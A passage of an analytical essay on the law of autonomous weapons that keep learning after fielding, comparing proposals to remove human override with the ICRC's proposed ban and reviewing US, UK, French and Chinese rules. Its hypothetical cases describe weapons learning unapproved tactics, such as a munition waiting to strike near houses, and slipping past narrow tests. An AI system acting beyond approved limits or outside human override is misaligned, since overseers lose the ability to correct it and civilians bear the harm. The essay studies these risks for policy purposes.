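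All this makes McFarland and Assaad's line hard to apply during operations, because stopping to measure whether an update raises the risk in effect means going back to retraining between missions. The line works better as a rule for designers, who can let a weapon learn without further review only what testers have already shown can't raise the risk by a relevant amount. A bounded correction to its aim might qualify, but a free choice of when and from where to attack almost certainly wouldn't.

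### Reviews within hours

The same 2025 symposium discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that targeting software no longer recognises them. Developers can retrain the software, but an army may need the new version within hours. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, McKee and Colclough (2025), two US Army officers, ask at what point such retraining requires a new legal review.

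They leave the question open, but the line McFarland and Assaad draw gives a usable answer. If the new version recognises tanks with tyres and makes no more mistakes than before about anything else, it can go back into use. Testers would have to check for likely mistakes, such as taking tractors or lorries loaded with tyres for tanks, before a lawyer could accept that the risk hadn't risen. In this case people release the update, so they have a chance to check it first.

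McKee and Colclough want the US Army to move some reviews closer to the front, because a single office at headquarters can't keep up. For example, legal advisers in units could write preliminary reviews, or headquarters could review a basic system and leave later modifications to lawyers in the theatre of war. They also suggest a faster central board, with AI to help sort and prioritise cases.

Buchan warns that although commanders and their legal advisers may carry out reviews, they might lack the technical knowledge to review complex AI, or be unable to reach the people who have it. A brigade lawyer given three hours to review a new neural network can do little more than read the test results. The proposal for a basic review at headquarters deals with this problem best, provided headquarters also specifies which changes may be approved in theatre and which tests those changes must pass.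 The brigade lawyer would then check whether an update stays within those terms, which is much easier than judging the network from scratch.

### When every unit learns something different

In an ordinary weapons review, lawyers examine one type of weapon, such as a missile, and their conclusion applies to every copy. McFarland and Assaad point out that this does not work if each weapon learns from its own experience. Two identical guns may behave differently after one spends a month in a desert and the other a month in a town, and in a large force it may not be feasible to review each one.

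A small risk in one weapon can become a near certainty across a large fleet. Suppose 500 guns learn independently, and each has a 1 per cent chance, between one review and the next, of adopting behaviour that the first review did not cover. The chance that at least one gun will do so is above 99 per cent, and on average five will. The condition that reviewers be sufficiently certain therefore has to apply to the whole fleet. To bring the fleet-wide chance down to 1 per cent, each gun's chance would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

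Inspecting a sample gives limited reassurance. If 10 of the 500 guns have learned something dangerous and reviewers examine 50 at random, they have about a one-in-three chance of missing all 10. If they find a dangerous gun, they won't know which of the 450 unexamined guns have the same problem, or whether some have a different problem.

An army could avoid the divergence by pooling experience and giving every gun the same update. Reviewers would then have one version to examine, but any mistake they missed would reach all 500 guns at once. Alternatively, the army could let the guns differ within the same learning scope and have reviewers approve the whole scope. This seems to be the only practical way to allow independent learning in a large fleet, and it requires a scope narrow enough for testers to cover its extremes as well as typical behaviour.

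Bruun and colleagues found broad agreement that people who use an autonomous weapon need some knowledge of how it works and how it will interact with its surroundings. A crew that has spent weeks with one gun may reasonably expect a replacement with the same model number to behave the same way. If the replacement learned somewhere else, the crew would need a record of what it has learned, in terms they can use, or a way to reset it to the version they know.

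Approving each unit separately also doesn't establish how the units will act together. One drone might learn to attack a convoy from the north, which is safe on the open road where it operates. Another might learn to wait at the southern end of the road, where vehicles slow down. Together they could drive the convoy into a village and attack it there, although neither has done anything its reviewers ruled out. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may show such emergent behaviour, and doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. Reviewers would have to test the drones in the groups the army plans to use, and test a group again when one of its drones learns something new.

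## Two opposed proposals: freedom to learn, and a ban on unpredictable weapons

If reviewers can't foresee everything a weapon will learn, a government can refuse to field it, or accept some unpredictable behaviour in return for better results. The ICRC wants a treaty requiring governments to refuse. Hua argues that a weapon that keeps learning may one day spare more civilians than one that waits for human approval, and that the law would then favour letting it keep learning without that approval.

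### The case for freedom to learn

Hua argues against requiring "meaningful human control", a term that the campaign group Article 36 coined in 2013. It isn't part of existing law, and its supporters disagree about what it requires. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes want a person to make a legal judgement before each attack. Peter Margulies would let a weapon act alone when people are too slow to approve each attack, as long as it requests human review in riskier places such as cities and people can override it at any time. Hua thinks that both versions are too strict and that some future weapons should have no override.

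The argument needs four premises, only one of which is purely legal.

| Premise | Type | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires care for civilians, not a minimum amount of human control | Legal | Lawyers disagree |
| In some situations, a learning weapon would harm fewer civilians without human approval than with it | Empirical | Untested |
| People can establish beforehand that the weapon will comply with the law | Empirical | Untested for weapons that learn in the field |
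| Engineers can make the weapon keep civilian harm as low as possible | Partly empirical, partly a value judgement | Untested in a weapon |

Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians but doesn't define the phrase. Hua interprets it by its purpose and concludes that the duty can't include human approval where that approval leads to more civilian casualties. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) similarly concludes that the rules on precautions require an analysis but don't require a human to carry it out. The ICRC points out that some of these rules address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This wording suggests people, but it doesn't establish how much they may decide in advance.

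The claim that a weapon might do better alone is harder to assess. Schieman recounts that Ronald Arkin made a version of it in a 2009 book, arguing that robots might follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. Hua adds that software that learns can process more intelligence than analysts can, and can update a plan as events unfold without passing it through several headquarters. Hua also argues that a supervisor who can't follow the software's reasoning won't notice a mistake in time, and that software that explains its decisions may leave out something vital or cause a critical delay.

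A supervisor may also reject a good decision because it looks strange. Hua calls this reverse automation bias, the opposite of the tendency to trust a machine despite signs that it is wrong. In Hua's example, a weapon selects target X, which would cause ten civilian casualties, and a supervisor switches to target Y, which looks more lawful. The example works only if Y would cause more casualties than X, so the article's figure of fewer than ten for Y is presumably a slip.

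Margulies treats whether human input protects civilians or puts them at greater risk as an empirical question. Suppose, for example, that a weapon proposes 1,000 strikes, 20 of which would harm civilians unlawfully (these numbers are invented). A supervisor cancels 15 of the 20 but also replaces 100 good choices with other targets, and 10 of those replacements harm civilians unlawfully. A later version of the weapon makes only 8 bad choices, and the supervisor is as skilled as before.

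| Version | Unlawful strikes by the weapon alone | Unlawful strikes with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 20 | 5 missed + 10 added = 15 |
| Later version | 8 | 2 missed + 10 added = 12 |

The supervisor makes the early version safer for civilians but the later version more dangerous. Hua could therefore be right about some future weapon even if the supporters of human approval are right about every weapon that exists today. Nobody seems to have published figures of this kind for a learning weapon. The dogfighting program Falco beat an expert pilot, but its simulator contained no civilians, so the result is evidence of its fighting skill but not of how well it would avoid harming civilians.

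But all the added harm in this example comes from the supervisor's power to choose a different target. If the supervisor could only cancel strikes, the totals would fall to 5 and 2, though 100 good strikes would also be lost. The law gives a further reason to keep the power to cancel, because attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The ICRC argues that if human intervention would reduce civilian harm, the rules on precautions may require an army to choose a weapon that allows it. Hua's case for removing the override completely is therefore convincing only where people are too slow even to cancel, or where cancelling a strike would put civilians in danger.

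The argument also doesn't depend on the weapon learning in the field. Hua's main evidence that machines can find better solutions than people is AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. A frozen model could have all the advantages in speed and judgement that Hua describes. Before removing the supervisor in the example, someone must test the weapon to know that it now makes 8 bad choices and not 20. Every later update puts that figure in doubt, so the case for letting a weapon act alone is weakest while it is still learning.

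### Schuller's test, and Hua's addition to it

For the judgement that must be made before a system is used, Hua adopts a test that Alan Schuller, a US Marine Corps officer, proposed in 2017. Schuller restated it in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, as a legal ban on creating systems whose authority and capabilities are so extensive that nobody can reasonably predict whether people can use them lawfully. Capabilities are physical, such as sensors, weapons and the ability to loiter. Authority comes from the software, which may follow fixed rules or may be a deep network that learns in the field.

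Whether a learning network passes Schuller's test depends on the weapon it controls and on where and how long that weapon operates. The same network might pass on a short-range gun that guards an empty stretch of sea but fail on a drone that circles a city for hours. Schuller judges a weapon mainly by its effects, less by the process that produces them, and suggests a standard somewhere between human performance and perfection. If the weapon meets the test, a human does not have to approve each attack.

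Hua thinks the test leaves out the operator. A weapon that behaves well alone may behave badly with a person who trusts it too much or interferes too often, so Hua wants developers to test it with many operators as well as in different terrain and weather. This proposal is sensible even if one rejects the rest of the argument. Such testing is harder if the weapon keeps changing, because operators' habits fit the version they practised with.

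Hua also wants the weapon to make compliance with the law as probable as feasible, a standard Hua calls "(feasible) optimal predictability, but at least reasonable predictability". The law excuses a soldier in the heat of battle from searching for the least harmful option, but software could compare the options quickly. Hua expects the extra programming to take almost no effort, since many learning systems already pursue whatever goal gives the highest score.

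The programming may be cheap, but choosing the score is not. A weapon that only tried to minimise civilian harm would never fire. Its designers must therefore balance harm against military value, for example with this formula:

score = military value − (weight × expected civilian casualties)

Suppose strike A has a military value of 10 and 2 expected casualties, while strike B has a value of 6 and 0.5 expected casualties. With a casualty weight of 1, A scores 8 and B scores 5.5, so the weapon selects A. With a weight of 4, A scores 2 and B scores 4, so it selects B. With a weight above 12, both scores are negative and it does nothing. Whoever sets the weight makes much of the proportionality judgement for strikes they haven't seen.

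Schuller's own work gives reason to doubt that this is easy. A machine that can tell who is a civilian can pursue the goal "do not kill more than five civilians", but it has no way to measure whether it is meeting the goal "do the right thing". Schuller expects most military leaders to agree that an army may not bomb an orphanage just to kill one soldier on the roof, but thinks people would argue endlessly about less extreme cases. A narrower version of Hua's proposal avoids part of the problem. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the law already requires attackers to choose the one that endangers civilians least. A weapon could make that comparison without a general rule for how many civilian deaths a given advantage justifies, though it would count only the civilians it detected.

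### The case for a ban on unpredictable weapons

The ICRC starts from a rule that already binds every state. Armed forces may not use weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A user who can't tell what will trigger a weapon, or what it will then do, can't direct it at a specific objective. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind, and calls the weapon indiscriminate by nature.

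It proposes putting this into a treaty as two rules. The first would make a weapon unlawful everywhere if its design prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining how it works and what effects it has. The second would make it unlawful to use an otherwise lawful weapon in circumstances where the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain these things. For example, a weapon that recognises military vehicles well in a desert may be predictable there but not on a motorway full of lorries.

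On weapons that change during use, the ICRC is most worried about machine learning that alters how a weapon works after an attack has begun, so that it applies force "in circumstances and in a manner unforeseen to the human user". The munition that learns to wait until vehicles park fits this description.

However, the ICRC proposes to ban unpredictable weapons, not all learning in the field, though it seems to regard learning as the main likely source of unpredictability. It writes that changes after activation "potentially" make a weapon indiscriminate and that such weapons would "likely" be indiscriminate. This wording makes sense if a few learning weapons can be shown to be predictable, but it also leaves every government free to declare its own weapon predictable enough.

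The historical part of the argument supports acting early. States tried to make anti-personnel mines safer with restrictions in 1980 and stricter ones in 1996, before most of them gave up and banned the mines in 1997. They banned blinding laser weapons before anybody fielded them, and the ICRC counts this among the most successful weapons bans. Learning in the field may still be at that early stage, since nobody has publicly documented a drone in Ukraine that does it. But unpredictability is harder to define than a blinding laser because it is a matter of degree, and an inspector examining two identical drones couldn't tell from the outside which one had its updates switched on.

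The ban is also only part of the ICRC's plan. Weapons it still allowed could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, for a limited time and in places without civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off where feasible, and the treaty would ban weapons that target people directly. These restrictions alone would make learning much safer, since a new tactic against warships far out at sea, for example, is unlikely to hurt civilians.

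Some of the usual replies to campaigners therefore don't answer the ICRC's proposal to ban unpredictable weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) concludes that distinction limits where, when and how armies may use autonomous weapons but can't justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The ICRC could accept that and still call for a ban on the unpredictable ones. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges objections that depend on the machine not being human, such as the objection that it can't feel compassion. The objection to blind firing doesn't depend on this, because it applies equally to a soldier who fires a mortar without a map.

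Some objections would remain even if a weapon passed every test of predictability. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, suggests that autonomous weapons could be fundamentally incompatible with the humanitarian ethos behind the law even if they followed every rule strictly. If that is right, Hua could be right on every empirical question and still not have shown that armies should use these weapons. But this objection would apply equally to frozen weapons and learning ones, so it gives no particular reason to limit learning.

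### Predictably lawful, with unpredictable tactics

Although opposed, the two proposals set a similar standard of predictability. Schuller asks whether lawful use is reasonably predictable, and the ICRC asks users to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study on which the ICRC worked with the research institute SIPRI, likewise calls for "reasonable certainty" about effects. But in Hua's account of Schuller's test, only the behaviour that matters to legal compliance has to be predictable, whereas the ICRC also wants people to understand and explain how the weapon functions.

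A system can be predictable in one respect and surprising in another. People couldn't foresee AlphaGo Zero's moves, but they knew the moves would be legal because a computer can check any move against the rules of Go. A weapon comes closest to this where its surroundings make every available tactic lawful. Schuller imagines an uncrewed submarine that hunts enemy submarines, and points out that its surroundings make the legal standards simpler to meet. If it learned a search pattern that no naval officer had thought of, it would still find only submarines, with hardly any civilians nearby. Its designers would need to keep it from targeting surrendering or neutral submarines, but the search pattern would have little effect on that.

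Over a village, whether an attack is lawful depends on the tactic, because a new tactic can change where and when the munition strikes. Nobody can predict that the munition will comply with the law without predicting roughly when and where it will attack.

So the answer depends on the worst tactic a weapon could learn. Users don't need to know which tactic it will adopt if the worst one would still be lawful where the army intends to use the weapon. Otherwise, they need to prevent the weapon from learning that tactic. This is close to the ICRC's demand that users judge all possible strikes when they activate a weapon, and to McFarland and Assaad's condition that each review cover everything the weapon could learn before the next review. If applied rigorously to learning in the field, Schuller's test allows much less freedom than Hua seems to want.

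Disagreement remains over whether probabilities are enough to anticipate a weapon's effects. The ICRC observes that users could predict complex swarms only in terms of probability, and finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects. But armies already rely on probabilities. A gunner may know that half the shells will land within 50 metres of the aim point without knowing which half. The gunner can plan around this because testers have measured the spread and it stays roughly the same.

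A frozen model with a well-measured error rate is in a similar position, as long as it operates in conditions like those of the tests. A weapon that learns in the field can change its error rate after testers have measured it. This seems to me the best argument for treating field learning differently, and it doesn't require anyone to reject probabilities in general. Neither Schuller nor the ICRC gives a number for "reasonable", so two reviewers could agree on a weapon's error rate and still disagree about whether the weapon passes.

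### Would the ban cover better aim?

Suppose a gun learns from each miss by a simple formula. It may correct its aim by up to 3 metres in any direction, and testers have fired it at those limits and in between. The user can understand how it learns, predict where its shots may land and explain afterwards why a shot landed where it did. The ICRC's ban probably wouldn't cover this gun, even though its functioning changes after activation. The ICRC's separate demand for a new legal review would still apply, because the learning affects how the gun engages targets.

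The ban is harder to apply to a system that learns to recognise targets better. A deep network that learns to recognise dusty radars might perform very predictably in tests even though nobody can explain why it matched a particular vehicle. The ICRC's wording requires understanding and explanation as well as prediction. The ICRC also lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects, and does not limit this to weapons that change in use. Read strictly, this raises doubts about many frozen models too.

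The word "sufficiently" allows a less strict reading. The ICRC says users need to know the sensors, the target profile, and the likely effects, including the risk of error. A user can know all this without being able to trace a decision through millions of parameters. On this reading, a frozen recognition model could meet the standard after good tests, and a capped correction to the gun's aim would meet it easily. A network that rewrote its own target profile would fail on either reading, because the user would no longer know what the profile was.

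### Who answers for a method nobody chose?

Suppose the radar-hunting munition has learned to wait until vehicles park, and an unlawful strike beside a row of houses kills a family. Punishing the munition would be pointless. The commander approved attacks on radar vehicles but didn't know it had learned to wait. The engineers designed the learning process but not the tactic, and the reviewers approved an earlier version.

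Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that nobody can, even in principle, predict what a machine that learns will do, so it would be unfair to hold its manufacturer or operator responsible. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

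Criminal law widens the gap. Hua notes that it generally covers only consequences a combatant could reasonably foresee, and that the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court defines knowledge as awareness that something will happen "in the ordinary course of events". A commander who has never heard of the waiting tactic hardly meets that definition. Hua accepts that nobody might be responsible for an unforeseeable failure, and concentrates on preventing one. The ICRC insists that humans remain accountable for attacks, but its paper does not address how to hold them to account. So neither Hua nor the ICRC says who should be held responsible for the family's deaths.

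One reply is that the people involved could foresee more than they admit. E-International Relations' *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* holds humans responsible for unintended effects as long as they were foreseeable, and regards even self-learning systems as machines that merely follow their programming. The commander couldn't foresee this particular tactic, but could foresee that a weapon allowed to change its tactics would find one nobody had examined. Releasing it anyway is a human choice, and a blameworthy one if there are houses nearby. I find this convincing as a moral argument, but it may not be enough for a war-crimes conviction, because knowing that something may go wrong is different from knowing that it will.

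*Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's law blog, says that humans still make the decision to launch an attack when a weapon selects its own targets, but that this decision may become broader and "more policy-like". Someone can still be identified as having made the decision, but blame becomes harder to assign because a person who approved a general policy can more easily deny having approved a particular strike.

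*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. There are accidents for which nobody deserves punishment, such as one caused by a shell defect that no inspection could have found. But an army chooses to let a weapon learn, so the results aren't bad luck in the way a hidden defect is. If nobody can be guilty of what a learning weapon does, commanders have a reason to prefer it for the attacks where accountability matters most.

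Punishment is only one of the things people want from responsibility, and the other duties remain even if no individual is criminally guilty. A state can still owe the family compensation. An army can owe them an explanation, which it can give only if the munition or its network recorded what it had learned. Somebody also has to stop the other munitions from doing the same thing.

Matthias's claim is also too general. The gun with a 3-metre limit learns, but its operator can still predict the area in which its shots will fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument as saying that people become less responsible as they lose the ability to control or intervene. The gap should therefore widen as the learning scope grows. An army could narrow the gap by having a named officer approve the scope. The officer would answer for any method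 within it, and the engineers for any failure of the limits. This would be fair only if the officer had the test results, enough time to study them and the power to refuse.

Hua's proposal to remove the override would make responsibility harder to assign, because nobody can blame an operator for failing to stop a weapon they had no way to stop. The ICRC's ban would close much of the responsibility gap by keeping the least predictable weapons out of use. Matthias dismissed that option as unrealistic, but he was writing about learning machines in general, and giving up one class of weapon that few armies seem to have is a much smaller sacrifice.

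## National rules for weapons that change after fielding

Hua and the ICRC disagree about what the law should allow. Several armed forces already have their own rules, and the most detailed public ones treat learning mainly as a testing problem. The United States requires new tests when a weapon changes, and also new approval from senior officials if the change is large enough. Britain's rules are similar but more general. The French and Chinese texts instead describe a kind of learning weapon as unacceptable, but both define it so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

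| Text | What triggers a duty or an objection | Does it separate targets from methods of attack? | Who must approve a change | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Any change after initial operational testing; a substantial change also triggers a senior review | Partly: it lists target sets separately but doesn't mention methods | Three senior officials, for substantial changes | The Pentagon, which can rewrite it |
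| Political Declaration (2023) | Self-learning or continuous updating | No | Not specified | Nobody: it is a political commitment |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Learning over time, or use in a new context | No | Officials in the ministry, depending on the risk | The Ministry of Defence |
| French ethics committee (2021) | A weapon that changes its own operating rules beyond a set framework | No, though it stresses rules on engaging targets | Not specified | Nobody: it is advice |
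| Chinese working paper (2022) | Learning that exceeds human expectations, together with four other features | No | Not specified | Nobody: it is a negotiating position |

### The American duty to test again

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, when deep learning had just begun to transform image recognition. The current public version is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, points out that one addition responds to deep learning by requiring the relevant staff to be able to audit and explain a weapon's technology and data sources. The only change to the definition of an autonomous weapon was the removal of the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

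Once a weapon has been through its initial operational testing, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate testing to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational testing directs how this testing is done.

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reads this rule as requiring a weapon to be tested again if machine learning changes its operating state. That is the natural reading, because although the rule doesn't mention machine learning, it makes no exception for changes that software makes to itself.

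It's less clear how the rule applies to a weapon that learns in the field. The directive doesn't explicitly require the new tests to finish before the weapon attacks again, but its purpose strongly suggests that they must, since the tests are meant to give people confidence in the weapon before it's used. If so, using a munition that updates itself in flight and then strikes would break the rule. Its developer could reply that testers already examined the learning process as part of the weapon, so an adjustment within the limits they tested isn't a change to the system. That reply is reasonable for a crosswind correction of a few degrees, but if it also covered a network whose parameters can all change, the duty to retest would almost never apply.

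Other parts of the directive fit retraining between missions much better. Testers must confirm that people can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. Before the weapon is fielded, they must also show that people can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

A frozen model can also need new tests, because changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use, such as new enemy camouflage, could make it fail. The owner must watch for these changes.

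### Would the tests catch a munition that waits?

Suppose the US fielded the radar-hunting munition, and its updates led it to wait until vehicles park. The directive requires testers to identify any new "operating state", defined as a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system. Each new or revised state needs its own tests. A change to the state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move between states, may require operational tests of the whole weapon.

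Whether waiting counts as such a change depends on how engineers write the matrix. Suppose they give the munition three options for the minute after it has matched a moving radar vehicle (the numbers are invented):

| What the munition does in the next minute | Chance before learning | Chance after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps tracking | 5% | 85% |
| Dives on the vehicle | 90% | 10% |
| Aborts | 5% | 5% |

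The change is obvious if the matrix contains probabilities. But a matrix that records only which moves are possible does not change, because the munition could always make all three. The directive's definition refers to a system's "ability" to change state, which fits the version without probabilities slightly better. A tester using that version could miss the most important thing the munition has learned.

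The general duty to retest any change would still apply, but it concerns "critical safety features", which the directive does not define. The munition still aborts when the radar goes silent, stays inside its area and responds to its operator, so a tester who checked only those features would pass it.

A tester who looked at the directive's wider aims probably wouldn't. They include minimising unintended engagements, which are defined to include unacceptable levels of collateral damage as well as strikes on the wrong object. But to find that damage, the tests would have to include villages where radar crews park.

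The directive is easier to apply to the munition that learns to associate trucks with radars and starts attacking trucks. Such a strike is an unintended engagement wherever it happens, and testers can detect the error using recorded scenes. So although the directive requires retesting after both kinds of learning, the tests are more likely to catch a bad change in how a weapon recognizes targets than in how it attacks them.

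### When senior officials must look again

Most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

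A modified weapon needs both approvals again if it differs so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. Under the directive, this can result from differences in algorithms, missions, operational environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures. This list is the closest the directive comes to separating what a weapon attacks from how it attacks, because it includes new types of target but not new tactics. A new tactic would have to count as a change in the algorithms or the mission.

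The list refers to "intended" target sets, which change if the Army decides to use the munition against trucks as well as radars, but not if the model drifts until it attacks trucks without anyone having intended it. The review would then depend on whether the algorithms had changed, and an engineer could argue that retraining altered only the parameters, not the algorithm.

That argument shouldn't succeed, because the review is meant to assess what the weapon will do. But whether it does succeed depends on how precisely the officials worded their approval. An approval for "attacks on mobile air-defence radars" still covers a munition that waits until vehicles park, while an approval for a dive within two minutes of a match, over open ground, does not. An approval that describes the method therefore limits learning much more than one that lists only targets.

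Many weapons are exempt from the senior review because they are semi-autonomous, meaning that they engage only targets an operator has selected. The definition expressly allows such a weapon to handle the "timing of when to fire". If an operator sends a munition after one particular radar, the munition could therefore learn to wait until that radar parks beside houses, and this change would need new tests but no new senior review. Selecting a type of radar isn't enough for the exemption, because the directive doesn't treat a type as a specific group of targets. A munition that circles an area and attacks any radar of that type it finds is therefore autonomous and needs the review.

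The exemptions also cover several systems that are likely to learn. Jammers that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment don't need the senior review, though they do need testing. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities at all, so it would not limit an American version of NATO's cyber-defence agent, even with full learning switched on.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules, which are in a different part of the directive. This is sensible in principle, since the tests are what would reveal a dangerous change, but people in a hurry may be tempted to decide that very little testing is "appropriate".

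The Pentagon must also have lawyers review the intended acquisition or modification of a weapon. The word "intended" causes the same difficulty here as it does with target sets. Nobody intended the munition to start waiting, so lawyers would review the change only if someone noticed it and sent it to them.

### A directive due for replacement

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

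The memorandum could make the revised rule looser or stricter. It says earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but it also requires rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary about the danger of a rushed rewrite and asked what would reduce the risks if a new version speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits the human judgement of commanders and operators. Of these changes, shorter testing would matter most for weapons that learn, because the existing rule relies almost entirely on tests.

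*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions without starting again. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. This could matter for the munition, whose updates have to come from elsewhere, because the directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons. A server that produces the updates may therefore fall outside the directive, even though every munition that receives an update has changed and needs new tests.

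One requirement in the memorandum bears more directly on learning. The government must ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system its forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. A manufacturer therefore couldn't send new tactics to munitions in the field without that approval. The requirement is probably aimed at suppliers and hackers, not at munitions that modify themselves. But an enemy who can stage decoys for a learning munition has some power to modify it. Read strictly, the requirement would rule out any learning in the field that an enemy could steer by controlling what the sensors detect.

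The directive binds the Pentagon's own staff but is not a statute, and the Pentagon can replace it. The defence act for fiscal 2026 contains a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable parts. A Senate committee has since approved a proposal that would write parts of the directive into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would be harder to change than the directive. That would help keep any testing requirement in place, but it could also lock in a definition that technology soon makes outdated.

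Outsiders can't easily tell how well the present rules work. Officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had been through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog, which found that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets and defeating camouflage, functions that need frequent retraining. The guidelines are separate from the duty to retest, but the directive requires weapons with AI to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI. The finding is therefore a reason to doubt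 that a duty to retest will always lead to a test.

### The Political Declaration

In 2023, the United States began promoting part of this approach to other states through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department counted 58 endorsing states in late November 2024, including Britain and France but not China or Russia. The declaration is not legally binding.

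Under one sentence of the declaration, states should ensure, through processes such as monitoring, that the critical safety features of "self-learning or continuously updating" military AI have not degraded. The American directive protects the same features through testing, which is a stronger remedy because it can happen before an attack, whereas monitoring may reveal a problem only during or after one. The declaration also calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, so a government that follows it would both test and monitor these systems.

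The sentence explicitly mentions learning, unlike the directive's retest rule, and it covers every military use of AI. It doesn't distinguish between learning to recognise a radar and learning when to attack it. It also doesn't make anyone responsible for approving updates, although the declaration elsewhere calls for senior officials to oversee weapons and other high-consequence uses.

Under the declaration, the owner of the munition that waits would have to monitor it. If the monitoring covers only the abort function and the boundaries of the search area, everything will look normal. To detect the new tactic, a government would have to record how long the munition waits and what is near the target when it strikes, which the declaration permits but doesn't require.

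### Britain's rule on reliability

Britain's main instruction is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It binds the ministry's own organisations and applies to suppliers through their contracts. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The principle on reliability requires the ministry to regularly review and test the limits within which a system should perform, particularly as the system learns over time or moves into a new context.

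This is a better trigger than a change in the code, because it also covers a munition that keeps the same software but moves from a desert to a town. Approval depends on the level of risk, and each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Unlike the American directive, the British principle does not list the changes that would send a weapon back to the people who approved it.

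The result of a review then depends on which performance limits the ministry has set. Suppose they require the munition to hit at least 80 per cent of the radars it attacks and to make no more than one wrong match in 100. After it learns to wait, it might hit 90 per cent without making more wrong matches. A review against those two limits would record an improvement. If the ministry had also set a minimum distance from houses, the review would show that the munition no longer met its requirements. Because Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, the new tactic might also need an Article 36 review.

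### French advice on weapons that rewrite their rules

In April 2021, the French defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended that France renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but continue research on autonomy. It distinguished these weapons from lethal weapons that merely include some autonomy. The committee's opinion doesn't bind the government, but it agrees with France's stated refusal to leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine.

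France defines the unacceptable kind of weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use, and can also calculate decisions and act on them without military command assessing the situation. Learning is therefore a major part of what France rejects, whereas the American definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't mention it.

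The munition could easily fall outside this definition. Suppose a commander sends it to one valley for six hours to attack air-defence radars. If it learns to wait for vehicles to park, it has arguably changed a rule on engagement, but it is still attacking radars in that valley within the six hours. The commander also assessed the situation before launch. On a plain reading, it is a weapon with some autonomy, which France may use under human control.

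If the munition learned to search the next valley because there are more radars there, it would be much closer to the forbidden kind, since it would have left its framework for a place that no commander had assessed. The French definition is therefore good at identifying changes to mission parameters, but it would cover a new method only if the framework restricted methods, for example by requiring the munition to attack on open ground. A commander could add such a requirement, which would make a definition written for extreme cases a useful limit on ordinary ones.

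### China's very narrow category

Since its 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks, China has described unacceptable weapons by nearly the same five features. One of them, which it calls evolution, is that a device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations. China's 2022 working paper kept the five features and added a separate category of acceptable autonomous weapons.

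Taken alone, this would be the strictest rule compared here, because it directly addresses the unforeseen result of learning, whether or not a safety feature still works. But the paper presents the five features together, which suggests that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all of them.

| Feature in the Chinese paper | Does the munition that learns to wait have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes |
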